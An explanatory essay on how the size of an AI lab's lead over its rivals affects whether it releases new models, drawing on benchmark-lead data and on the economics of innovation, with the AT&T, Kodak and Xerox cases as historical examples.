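# How the size of an AI lab's lead over its rivals changes its incentive to release models

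## What a lead is and what a lab weighs before a release

AI labs are companies that train large AI models, which are programs that learn from text, code and images to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Labs earn money from their models by charging for access, through subscriptions or by the amount of text a customer sends and receives. When a lab has trained a model stronger than its last one, it can sell access to everyone, admit only some customers, or keep the model for its own staff. A common argument holds that a lab has to release the model if its rivals are close behind, because they will take its customers while it waits, but can take its time or not release at all if they are far behind.

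### Release, restricted release and internal use

A frontier model is about as capable as the best model any lab has at the time. A lab releases a model by making it available to outside customers, normally over the internet, while the model itself stays on the lab's computers. Some labs also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026.

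A restricted release is open only to selected customers. In November 2026 Anthropic gave the same underlying model both a restricted and an ordinary release. Every paying subscriber could use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse. Organizations that wanted Claude Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical research had to apply, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. At about the same time OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. The business news site PYMNTS reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

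Internal use is a lab's use of a model for its own work, whether or not customers ever get it. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all spend months in internal testing and refinement before their release. Some tools stay internal, such as a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data and encourages its engineers to use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it planned to hold that model back for months.

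### Public and private leads

A lab's lead is the number of months its nearest rival needs to reach the same capability. The public lead compares the best model each lab has released. The private lead also counts unreleased models, so the lab that is ahead publicly may be behind privately.

Anthropic in March 2026 is a likely example. Its best released model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 155.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so OpenAI's public lead of 3.6 points comes to about three months. But Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) recounts that Anthropic announced in April that this model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners had already been using it to find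 and fix them. Mythos Preview probably put Anthropic ahead in private, but nobody outside OpenAI can be sure, because that also depends on what unreleased models OpenAI had that month.

On June 9, 96 days after GPT-5.4 Pro came out, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which beat it on the index. That was very close to the three months that the gap in scores implied. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic may well have spent part of that time with an unreleased model that could already beat OpenAI's. A public lead measures how long a rival took to release an equally good model, which can be longer than it took to build one.

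A lab deciding on a release does not know its private lead either. It knows its own models and its rivals' products, but has to guess what its rivals have not released. A lab that is six months ahead in public may be two weeks away from a rival's launch, so it acts on its forecast of that launch.

### What a release brings and what it costs

The obvious gain from a release is sales. A release also keeps customers who would otherwise go to a rival. This second gain depends directly on the lead, because customers leave only if a rival offers something as good.

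One cost of a release is cannibalization, because some buyers of the new model only switch from an older one they were already paying the lab for. A higher price offsets some of the loss. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per unit of text for GPT-6 Astra as for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and compares AI models. Close rivals make such increases harder to sustain, and Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 below the model it replaced. A release also takes computing capacity from research, because chips used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time and a lab can't get more chips quickly.

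A release also helps rivals, who can train their own models on the new model's outputs, a practice called distillation, or use the model to do their research faster. Delaney and Acharya put most weight on the faster research. They argue that a company with sole use of a model that speeds up research has good reason not to sell it to competitors, and that this reason gets stronger as models approach human level in technical work. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but their examples are weaker evidence for it, because OpenAI could have held back its mathematics model for months just to finish and test it.

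Labs also weigh other factors. User feedback helps improve later models, a strong public model attracts researchers, and investors want to see growth (Anthropic released Fable 5.2 shortly before its expected stock market debut). But a state may want a capability kept secret.

The claim under test is that close rivals force a lab to release its models and that a decisive lead removes this pressure. A lead is decisive if it is long enough that no rival can take the lab's customers while the lab waits. One half of the claim can be true without the other, and an example with invented numbers helps show where.

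Suppose a lab's current model earns $100 million a month and a new model that replaced it would earn $130 million. If no rival is close, releasing the new model adds $30 million a month. Now suppose a rival is about to launch an equally good model. The old model's earnings would fall to $40 million, while the new one would earn $110 million against that competition, so releasing it adds $70 million. If the computing capacity a release uses and the help it gives rivals together cost the lab $50 million a month, the lab should hold the model back in the first case and release it in the second, which fits both parts of the common argument.

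This result assumes that the new model mostly serves customers the lab already has. If the model can do work that the old one could not, and would earn $200 million a month, releasing it adds $100 million a month even with no rival nearby, so the lab releases in both cases. A long lead removes the threat of losing customers but not the attraction of new revenue. Whether a decisive lead ends the incentive to release therefore depends on how much new demand the model creates and how much the lab could gain by keeping the model to itself.

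### Inventing is not releasing

Economists have studied for decades how competition affects a firm's incentive to invent, but their findings don't apply directly to AI releases because the two decisions compare different things. A firm considering a research project weighs the profit it expects from the invention against the cost of the research. By the time a lab considers a release, it has already paid for the research, so it chooses between selling access to the model now and keeping it internal, perhaps to sell access later.

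Let R be the lab's profit if it releases the model, K its profit if it keeps the model inside, N its profit if it had never built the model, and F the cost of building it. Then:

- the lab builds the model if the larger of R and K, minus N, exceeds F;
- the lab releases the model if R exceeds K.

The cost F and the profit N matter a great deal to the first decision but do not appear in the second, so the incentives to build and to release can move in opposite directions. If a model becomes more useful for the lab's own research, K rises, and the lab has more reason to build such models and less reason to release them. A finding that competition makes firms invent more, or less, applies to the first decision and does not show how competition affects the second.

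Many products are of little use to their makers until they are sold. A company that invents a drug gains nothing from leaving it unsold, except that the patent may block a rival, so it nearly always wants to sell it. But a model that can write code or run experiments is useful to the lab even without customers. A lab that holds a model back in May can also still release it in August, so withholding is often a delay, and the question becomes how long the lab can wait.

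### How long public leads have lasted

The longest record of public leads comes from the same Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests with scores between 0 and 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, describes a statistical model that uses no information about release dates or computing power. It gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and finds the values that best fit all the scores together:

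expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. On a test with a steep slope, a small gain in capability changes the score a lot. Because models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the fit can be used to compare two models that never took the same one. Epoch AI arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index was new, models that scored 5 points higher could complete tasks roughly twice as long.

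OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days, from its release on March 14, 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on February 29, 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026. They stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 stayed longest, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* put this as the lead having "changed hands 17 times". That is true of models but not of labs, because a lab often overtakes itself. In the table that Epoch AI published in September 2026, 17 models set a new record after GPT-4, and only nine of those records moved the top place to a different lab. The median of seven weeks therefore understates how far ahead the labs were. A better measure of a lead is the time until some other lab released a model with at least the same score. The dates and scores in the September table give these intervals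 for eight of the record holders:

| Model | Lab | Released | First model from another lab to equal it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | o1-mini | 84 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
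| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

Among the record holders between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, the median lead was about three months. That is longer than seven weeks, but still short for a company that would like to hold back a finished product. Because leads have been this short, the public record since 2023 has many cases relevant to the first half of the claim but hardly any relevant to the second. GPT-4 is the only model whose public lead lasted close to a year.

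The individual figures are uncertain because Epoch AI ranks models by their best-estimate scores and counts any increase, however small, as a change at the top. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by a third of a point, when the 90% interval around GPT-4's score was nine points wide. The long lead of o3 is also doubtful, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 12 weeks but did not count as a change at the top.

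Epoch AI also recalculates old scores whenever it adds models and tests, which can change who was first. Its July edition had GPT-5.5 Pro leading at the end of June, but by September it had Claude Fable 5 ahead from June 9. Later in July GPT-5.6 Sol was first, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, but the September table has it behind both Fable 5 and Opus 5. Artificial Analysis, which uses a different set of tests, had Opus 5 first that month and Sol two points behind. The margins at the top are small on both indices, so which model leads depends partly on the index used.

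Private leads do not appear in this record. Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results to score a model, and outsiders cannot test a model they cannot access. Its July data list an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics, both without scores. Highly specialized models can also score low even if they excel in their own field, so a lead in mathematics or computer security might not show up in the index.

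This matters most when AI systems do much of the work of AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes its method as a way to detect the sudden acceleration that such automation might cause, but the method can detect it only through models that someone has tested. If a lab automated its research, gained a year's lead and kept the resulting models for internal use, the index would still place it at the level of its last release.

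## Bell Labs, Kodak and Xerox: inventions held back by their owners

If a long lead lets a company hold back its best product, companies with few rivals should often have done so. The usual examples are three American companies. AT&T, which had a monopoly of the US telephone system, built an answering machine in the 1930s but did not offer one to customers until about 1950. Kodak, which sold most of the country's film, built a digital camera in 1975. Xerox, which dominated copying machines, built a personal computer in 1973 but left others to create the market for it. In the popular account, each company suppressed its invention to protect the product it already sold. Economists have a more exact version of this explanation, which fits some of the three cases better than others.

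### The replacement effect

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) compared an invention's value to a monopolist with its value to an inventor who supplies a competitive industry. Suppose demand for a product is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. Each unit costs 60 to make, and an invention cuts the cost to 50.

Before the invention, the monopolist does best by selling 20 units at a price of 80, which earns it 400. Afterwards it does best by selling 25 units at 75, which earns it 625, so the invention is worth 225 to the monopolist.

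A competitive industry starts with a price of 60, sells 40 units and makes no profit. An inventor can license the new process to the firms for a royalty of 10 a unit. Including the royalty, the firms' costs stay at 60 a unit, so they still sell 40 units and the inventor collects 400. If the royalty were higher, the firms would go back to the old method.

So the same invention is worth 400 to the inventor and 225 to the monopolist. The monopolist was already earning 400, which the new profit replaces, while the inventor had no earlier profit to replace. The economist Jean Tirole later called this the replacement effect. The monopolist also sells less, so the cost saving applies to fewer units. Arrow proves that the monopolist's gain is always less than the cost saving on its new output, which here is 10 × 25 = 250. The inventor collects the saving on the full competitive output, which is 10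 × 40 = 400.

The gap depends on the size of the invention:

| Unit cost after the invention | Monopolist's gain | Inventor's earnings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20 | 40 | 1.98 |
| 50 | 225 | 400 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 1.25 |

Once the new cost is 20 or less, the inventor's best price is at most 60, and the old method offers no competition. Economists call such an invention drastic. For drastic inventions, the gap stays at 400, the monopolist's old profit, while the gains keep growing as the cost falls. The replacement effect therefore matters less as improvements get larger.

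Arrow's result concerns the decision to invent and does not explain why a company would shelve an invention it already has, because a monopolist with the new process earns 625 by using it and 400 by ignoring it. Shelving a finished product to protect an old one makes sense only if the new product would lower the company's total profit, for example by earning less per customer than the old one.

Arrow also defines monopoly strictly, as a market that no other firm can enter. He treats a temporary monopoly, which new firms can challenge with their own inventions, as closer to competition. By that definition, an AI lab with a public lead of three months is not a monopolist.

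### A rival that may get the invention first

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist may have to worry about somebody else's invention. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, likens their model to an auction in which the company that spends most on research is certain to win the patent. In the example above, a rival that wins the patent can make the product for 50 and sell it just below 60, which earns it about 400 and leaves the incumbent with nothing. If the incumbent wins, it earns 625, so it will pay up to 625 for the patent, while the rival will pay only up to about 400. The incumbent can outbid the rival because a single seller earns more than two competing sellers together.

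The incumbent gains 400 of that 625 by keeping the rival out and only 225 by using the process, so it could leave the patent unused and still get most of the benefit.

The two results fit into one formula. Let p be the chance that a rival gets the invention if the incumbent does not. Without the invention the incumbent expects to earn 400 × (1 − p), so owning it is worth

625 − 400(1 − p) = 225 + 400p.

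The value rises from Arrow's 225 when no rival is in sight (p is 0) to Gilbert and Newbery's 625 when a rival is certain to succeed (p is 1). Once p passes about 44%, the incumbent values the invention more than an outsider would. The formula is cruder than either model, but it shows how a lead affects the incentive. The further ahead a company is, the lower p is over the next few months, and the less the company gains from getting the next invention early.

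According to Gilbert, the 1982 result holds only if the biggest spender is nearly certain to win, the patent blocks every other way into the market, and the winner does not sell its rights to the loser. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, challenged the last condition. He argued that if companies can trade patents, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race.

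*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) rejects the assumption that research is certain to succeed. In its model, as Gilbert describes it, the probability that a company has succeeded by time t is 1 − e^(−ht), and spending more on research raises the success rate h without guaranteeing success. The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until one of the companies succeeds, so spending more brings forward the end of that profit, while a challenger has no such profit to lose. If the invention would cut the cost to 10, either company would earn 2,025 by winning, but the incumbent would gain less because it already earns 400 and the challenger earns nothing. The incumbent therefore invests less than the challenger and wins less than half the time.

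Gilbert accepts this for drastic inventions but not in general. He gives an example with plausible numbers in which the old product remains a close substitute for the new one and the incumbent invests more than twice as much as a challenger. In *Innovation by Leaders*, Etro finds that the replacement effect disappears when anyone can enter the race and the incumbent can commit to its spending beforehand. If an outsider will succeed anyway, the incumbent loses its old profit whatever it does.

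None of these economic models applies directly to AI, because the first lab to build a model does not get an exclusive right to that level of capability. The holder of a perfect patent can keep rivals out even while leaving the invention unused, but a lab's advantage lasts only until a rival has an equally good model. If two companies could both produce at a cost of 50 and sold identical products, competition would push the price down to 50 and neither would make a profit.

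### AT&T and the answering machine

Clarence Hickman, an engineer at AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, started from the telegraphone, a machine by the Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen that recorded sound magnetically on steel wire. The wire had to run at six to ten feet a second. In *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape*, Hickman describes replacing the wire with a thin steel tape and placing the magnetic poles directly opposite each other on its two sides. This kept the magnetic pattern narrow, so the tape could run at 16 inches a second, or 8 for speech. Hickman said the idea "did not require much brain" in a 1978 letter that Brady (1999) published in *Clarence Hickman #2*.

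By 1934 he had a working answering machine. For six months that year, people who called Bell Labs heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message, according to Air & Space's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*. AT&T did not offer such a machine to its customers for another 17 years.

The popular version goes further. According to Communications of the ACM, AT&T ordered Bell Labs to stop all research into magnetic tape and concealed Hickman's work so well that nobody knew of it until the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's laboratory notebook in the 1990s. *Suppressing Innovation* (1993), Clark's study, is the main source for all the later accounts. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, Clark writes that upper management hid the engineers' successes and that AT&T "refused to develop magnetic recording for consumer use".

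There is good evidence that AT&T refused to sell the technology to consumers, but not that it kept it secret. Hickman published his method in the *Bell System Technical Journal* in the later 1930s, with diagrams and performance curves, and his paper cites his own 1933 article and a colleague's from 1935. Some of the work also continued. Around 1942 Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, brought out a steel-tape recorder called the Mirrophone, which held one minute of sound, according to Bonhams' *Magnetic Recording* (2018). *Mirrorphone, 1942* recounts that radio stations, drama groups and speech classes used it to let speakers hear themselves. AT&T held back the recorder that it thought threatened its telephone business, but sold this one, which did not.

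AT&T feared that people would talk less on the telephone if somebody might be recording them. An executive wrote in 1930 that such a device "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". Business people might worry that a recording could undo a written contract, and callers with something to hide might stop calling. The published figures for this second group are unreliable. Communications of the ACM reports an AT&T estimate that about two-thirds of all calls were obscene or ethically dubious. Air & Space gives a figure of up to a third of business at risk, and traces the claim to the American Telegraphone Company. That company had tried and failed to sell Poulsen's machine, and had good reason to blame AT&T.

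If AT&T believed anything like this, shelving the machine was rational, because its profit came from calls and sales of answering machines could hardly have made up for losing a large share of them. The belief was wrong, since people kept using telephones after recorders became common. AT&T also found a safer way to meet the same demand. From 1936, according to Recording History's *AT&T's Response*, small businesses could forward their calls to answering services, where live operators took messages on switchboards leased from the telephone company.

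AT&T could wait because it controlled what people connected to its lines. It forbade other companies' answering machines, and its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, backed the ban for years. AT&T's technical lead was much less durable. During the Second World War, the Armour Research Foundation and its licensee General Electric made up to a few thousand wire recorders, according to Recording History's *Wire Recorders in World War II*. Former Armour employees founded Magnecord in 1946, and it became one of the leading makers of tape recorders, according to Recording History's *The Wire Recorder and Tape Recorder in Competition*. German tape technology, imported after the war, replaced Hickman's steel tape.

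So others overtook AT&T in magnetic recording while it still controlled the answering machine. According to Morton's *Answering Machines*, Bell companies first leased the machines in 1950, after new regulations had let outside makers sell theirs. Sales took off much later, partly because most local phone companies stopped enforcing the remaining restrictions after AT&T's breakup in 1984. Morton also credits falling costs, so AT&T's resistance doesn't explain the whole half-century between Hickman's machine and common home use.

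### Kodak and the digital camera

Kodak's position in the 1970s was nearly as strong. *The last Kodak moment?* (*The Economist*, 2012) put Kodak's share of American film sales in 1976 at 90%. The company earned most from the film, processing chemicals and paper that people kept buying after they had bought a camera.

Steven Sasson, a Kodak engineer, built his digital camera in 1975 using a new type of light-sensitive chip. It took black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, needed 23 seconds to store each one on a cassette and displayed them on a television set. *Kodak's First Digital Moment* (Estrin, 2015), which draws on interviews with Sasson, reports that managers could not see why anyone would want to look at photographs on a television. They asked when the technology would compete with film, and Sasson guessed 15 to 20 years.

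Kodak had little to withhold for the first decade or more after it invented the digital camera in 1975. The camera was not a product that Kodak could have sold, and the company made the design public by patenting it in 1978. Sasson's forecast was also about right. The popular account, in which Kodak hid the camera to protect film and went bankrupt in 2012 as a result, omits these facts.

The better evidence comes from 1989. By then Sasson and his colleague Robert Hills had built a digital camera with 1.2 million pixels, image compression and a memory card. Sasson told Estrin that the marketing department could have sold it but chose not to, because it would have cut into film sales. He was recalling this 26 years later, but none of the three histories offers a more direct statement of the cannibalization motive. The motive also fits the requirement for shelving a finished product, because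 a customer who switched from film to a digital camera paid Kodak once and then stopped buying film.

Even so, the delay was short. In 1991 Kodak began selling a professional digital camera built around a Nikon body, mainly to news photographers, and in 1994 it made one of the first consumer digital cameras for Apple. The professional camera was too expensive to threaten much of the film business. Kodak also licensed its digital patents, and Estrin reports that Sasson's patent earned billions of dollars before it expired in 2007.

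Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, argues in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016) that management saw digital photography coming but had no way to keep the company's profits. He rejects the story that it ignored the technology. Colour film was extremely hard to make because many chemical layers had to be coated evenly at high speed, and only a couple of companies could challenge Kodak. Digital cameras, however, were built from parts that any electronics company could buy. Kodak became one of the leading sellers of digital cameras in the United States, but against Sony, Canon and many others it could not earn what it had earned from film. Smartphones then took most of the market.

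Shih has a reputation to defend, since he was in charge for six of the years in question. His argument about what an earlier release would have achieved is still persuasive, because Kodak would have faced the same low barriers to entry a few years sooner. His argument explains less about 1989. The two accounts are compatible, because poor prospects in digital cameras made Kodak's film profits more worth protecting while they lasted.

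### Xerox and the Alto

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), founded in 1970, produced one invention that the company sold and another that it mostly kept for itself. The second was the Alto, a single-user computer that first ran in 1973. It had a mouse, a screen that could show any image and, soon afterwards, a network connection. Xerox built perhaps 2,000 of them. Most went to its own researchers and offices, and some to universities and government departments. In AI terms, this was internal use with a small restricted release.

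The popular account, in which Xerox invented the personal computer and then ignored it, takes its title and much of its content from Smith and Alexander's *Fumbling the Future* (1988). One common explanation is that Xerox made its money from paper copies and feared a paperless office. Hiltzik thinks it is too simple to call this a blunder. His history of PARC, *Dealers of Lightning* (1999), draws on interviews with many of the people involved. An Alto cost more than $10,000 to build. Xerox's salespeople leased copiers to large organizations, and nothing in that business prepared the company to sell cheap computers to individuals.

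Xerox came closest to selling the Alto in 1976 and 1977, when some of its staff proposed a version for manufacture. The company chose the 850 instead, a word processor from its office products division in Dallas. That division was protecting its own product, but the product was a typing machine that Xerox had yet to establish, rather than the copiers that earned its profits.

Xerox did sell the laser printer, though IBM launched one first. Gary Starkweather began work on it at Xerox's laboratory in Webster, New York, where his superiors discouraged him, and moved to PARC in 1971. Xerox released its printer, the 9700, in 1977. The business became worth billions of dollars and, by Hiltzik's estimate, repaid the cost of PARC many times over. The printer used the machinery of a Xerox copier, the existing sales force could sell it, and it increased the number of pages on which Xerox earned money.

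Xerox also faced more competition in those years. Its patents had kept most rivals out of plain-paper copying, but a 1975 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to license them, and Japanese companies soon took much of the market for small copiers. Even so, Xerox brought the printer to market but not the Alto, which suggests that close competition does not force companies to release every finished invention. Xerox did release a successor to the Alto, the Star, in 1981, but a single workstation cost $16,595. IBM introduced a personal computer for $1,565 the same year. Apple, whose engineers had seen PARC's work in 1979, launched the Macintosh in 1984 for $2,495.

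The replacement effect explains little of the difference between how the Alto and the laser printer fared at Xerox. The Alto did not clearly threaten copier sales, and Altos connected to laser printers might well have increased printing. What Xerox knew how to make and sell explains more of the difference. An AI lab has much less of this problem, since it can usually offer a new model to existing customers through the same website and programming interface.

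### Measuring the effect in hard disk drives

Famous cases can't show how common such delays are, because companies that release inventions on time get less attention for it. Mitsuru Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) instead studies a whole industry, using trade reports on the world's hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. During that period, the standard drive for desktop computers shrank from 5.25 to 3.5 inches. On average, companies that made the older drives were slower to start producing the new ones than companies without an older product.

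Igami separates three possible causes. Cannibalization should slow the incumbents, because the new drives take sales from the old. Preemption should speed them up, because each new producer leaves less profit for the rest. Development costs could slow them or speed them up, depending on which group could develop the new drives more cheaply.

He first estimates from prices and sales how readily buyers switched between the two sizes. He combines this estimate with a model of competition between the makers to calculate the profit each firm would earn for any number of firms selling old drives, new drives or both. He then treats the decisions to enter, switch or leave as a game in which every firm looks ahead to what the others will do, and finds the development costs that best reproduce the firms' actual choices. Finally, he reruns the game, removing one cause at a time. To remove cannibalization,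 for example, he has incumbents decide whether to make the new drives without counting the sales their old drives would lose.

In the disk drive industry, cannibalization accounts for at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and newcomers, even though incumbents had strong preemption motives and could develop the new drives more cheaply. This is much better evidence for the replacement effect than the three company histories. It also counts against the simplest form of the common argument, because disk drive makers had many rivals and no secure monopoly, yet concern for their old products still slowed them down.

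The 57% is a share of the gap between the two groups, not of the whole time a company took. It also depends on the model's assumptions about how firms compete and what they expect. Igami's estimate combines the decision to develop and produce a new drive with the decision to release it, so some of the delay he measures came before a firm had a finished product to withhold.

### Whether a new AI model replaces its maker's profits

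A new AI model takes sales from its predecessor, often within days. Releasing it costs the lab what the old model would have kept earning. Kodak could expect years of film sales, but a lab with a typical public lead of about three months can expect a rival to catch up in that time, so it has little profit from the old model to protect.

Prices can also fall before any rival catches up. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% in June 2025, less than two months after releasing it, while o3 still led Epoch AI's index. The company said it had made the model cheaper to run, so its profit per customer may have fallen much less than the price. But a company can't plan for decades around a model that loses most of its price in two months, the way Kodak could around film.

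The price customers pay after switching also matters. OpenAI earned more revenue when a customer moved the same work from GPT-5.6 Sol to the more expensive GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic charged less for Fable 5.2 than for its earlier model, so it needed lower running costs or more use to gain from the switch. Flat subscriptions come closest to Kodak's problem, because a subscriber who moves to a model that needs more computing for each answer pays the same monthly fee and so earns the lab less. This is much easier to fix than Kodak's loss of film sales to digital cameras, because labs can limit each subscriber's use of the new model or reserve it for a more expensive plan.

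A lab can generally run a new model on the chips that served the old one, so a release doesn't make its equipment obsolete. Kodak, by contrast, could not use its coating machines to make image sensors. If the lab's chips are fully occupied and the new model earns more per hour of computing, it makes sense to retire the old model quickly to free capacity for the new one.

Retiring an older model can upset customers. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users complained that it restored the older model for paying users within days. Some customers evidently did not see GPT-5 as a full replacement.

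Arrow's ranking may not hold for such products, because a seller can offer the old and new versions side by side and charge more to customers who value the better one. Gilbert describes a model by Greenstein and Ramey in which this strategy makes a new product worth more to a monopolist than to a newcomer. *Product Innovation Incentives* also finds that the ranking can reverse when the new product is better than the old one. Labs follow this strategy when they sell large and small models at different prices. The strategy gives a leader a reason to release its stronger model, because only a released model can attract the customers who would pay most.

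The risk that a new model will take sales from an old one is therefore a weak reason for an AI lab to hold it back. Those lost sales reduce the gain from a release, but the release causes a loss only if the new model earns less from the same customers than the old one would have. A company may have a stronger reason to wait if the model threatens another of its businesses. Before ChatGPT appeared, Google had unreleased chatbots that might have displaced its search advertising business, so its position was closer to AT&T's than to that of a lab that sells only models.

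## Intel, AMD and a laboratory race: does a leader slow down?

AT&T, Kodak and Xerox each had a strong hold on their main market when they made their inventions, whereas several AI labs are close in ability and keep overtaking each other. Economists have a family of models for this kind of contest, in which companies improve their technology one step at a time. Most of these models explain how much research a company does, rather than whether it sells the result. They still help with the common argument because they show when a leader has reason to slow down, and in one of them a leader can keep a finished invention off the market.

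### A race one step at a time

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) describes an industry with two firms that make the same product. Each innovation cuts a firm's cost per unit by the same factor. The firms are either neck and neck, with equal costs, or one is a single step ahead. The gap can't get bigger, because whenever the leader innovates again, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology.

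Suppose that each step halves the cost and that customers spend a total of 1 per period whatever the price. A leader one step ahead can set its price at the laggard's cost, take every sale and keep half the revenue, 0.5, as profit. The laggard earns nothing. If the firms are neck and neck, their profits depend on how much they collude. With perfect collusion they split the leader's profit and earn 0.25 each. Without any collusion the price falls to cost and neither earns anything.

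So a firm gains 0.25 by getting ahead of a colluding equal and 0.5 by getting ahead of a fiercely competing one. The leader's profit is the same in both cases, but competition doubles the gain from pulling ahead because it lowers the profit from staying level. This is called the escape-competition effect. In the model, competition is measured by Δ, the share of the leader's profit that a neck-and-neck firm gains by pulling ahead, which runs from 0.5 with perfect collusion to 1 with no collusion.

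A firm that spends n²/2 per period on research succeeds at a rate of n, so a firm with n = 0.5 succeeds once every two periods on average. A laggard can also copy the leader, which adds h to its success rate at no cost.

Each firm increases its research until a slightly higher success rate costs more than it is worth. With this cost function, the best rate n equals the value of a success. For a neck-and-neck firm, that value is the difference between being ahead and being level, including the effect on all later profits. If firms do not discount the future, the condition simplifies to

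n²/2 + hn = Δπ,

where π is the leader's profit. The right-hand side is the immediate gain from pulling ahead. The term with h is there because easy copying ends a lead sooner. Solving for n gives

n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h.

The same method gives the laggard's rate of success from its own research, m:

m = √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n.

More competition raises n but lowers m. A laggard that catches up only draws level with its rival, and competition reduces the profit of level firms. Catching up also gives the laggard a chance to take the lead later, which makes up for some of that loss but never all of it. Economists call this discouragement the Schumpeterian effect, after Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that market power encourages innovation.

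### Why innovation rises and then falls

The total amount of innovation also depends on how often the firms are neck and neck. Either firm can break a tie, so a tie ends at a rate of 2n, while a lead ends at a rate of m + h. If s is the share of time the firms spend neck and neck, the two kinds of change must balance in the long run:

2ns = (m + h)(1 − s).

The industry then produces 4ns innovations per period. Half of them are catch-ups by the laggard, so the best technology advances half as often.

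With costs that halve at each step (π = 0.5) and a copying rate of h = 0.3, the formulas give:

| Competition (Δ) | Research rate of each neck-and-neck firm (n) | Research rate of a laggard (m) | Time spent neck and neck | Innovations per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

As competition goes from its weakest to its strongest, neck-and-neck firms raise their research rate by 59% and laggards cut theirs by 37%. When competition is weak, firms stay level for a long time, so more competition mainly pushes them to do more research. When competition is strong, one firm is usually ahead, so more competition mainly discourages the other from catching up. Total innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, which is why the curve is called an inverted U.

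The curve is an inverted U only if h/√π lies between about 0.2 and 0.66. If copying is harder than that, more competition always reduces innovation, and if copying is easier, it always increases innovation. The inverted U is also shallow, since total innovation stays within about 9% of its peak anywhere in that range, and within 3% in the example.

The leader does no research in this model because the model assumes the gap can't exceed one step, so a leader gains nothing from another success. The 2005 model therefore can't show whether a company with a long lead would slow down.

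AI labs with public leads of about three months are nearly neck and neck, so the escape-competition effect gives them a strong reason to keep improving their models. It also gives them a reason to release those models, because the reward for pulling ahead comes entirely from selling the better product. A lab that builds a better model but doesn't release it faces the same price competition as before.

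### Leads of more than one step

In the model of *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000), a lead can be any size. Leaders keep doing research, though usually less than neck-and-neck firms, because each further step adds less profit. If costs halve at each step and the firms sell identical products, the first step ahead adds 0.5 to a firm's profit, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125.

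How much a leader slows down depends on the size of the steps. The model uses steps of 13.5% to match American growth and research spending after the Second World War, and at that size the first three steps add 0.119, 0.105 and 0.092. When steps are very small, leaders and neck-and-neck firms do almost the same amount of research. A leader that improves its product a little at a time therefore has much less reason to slow down than one that has just made a breakthrough.

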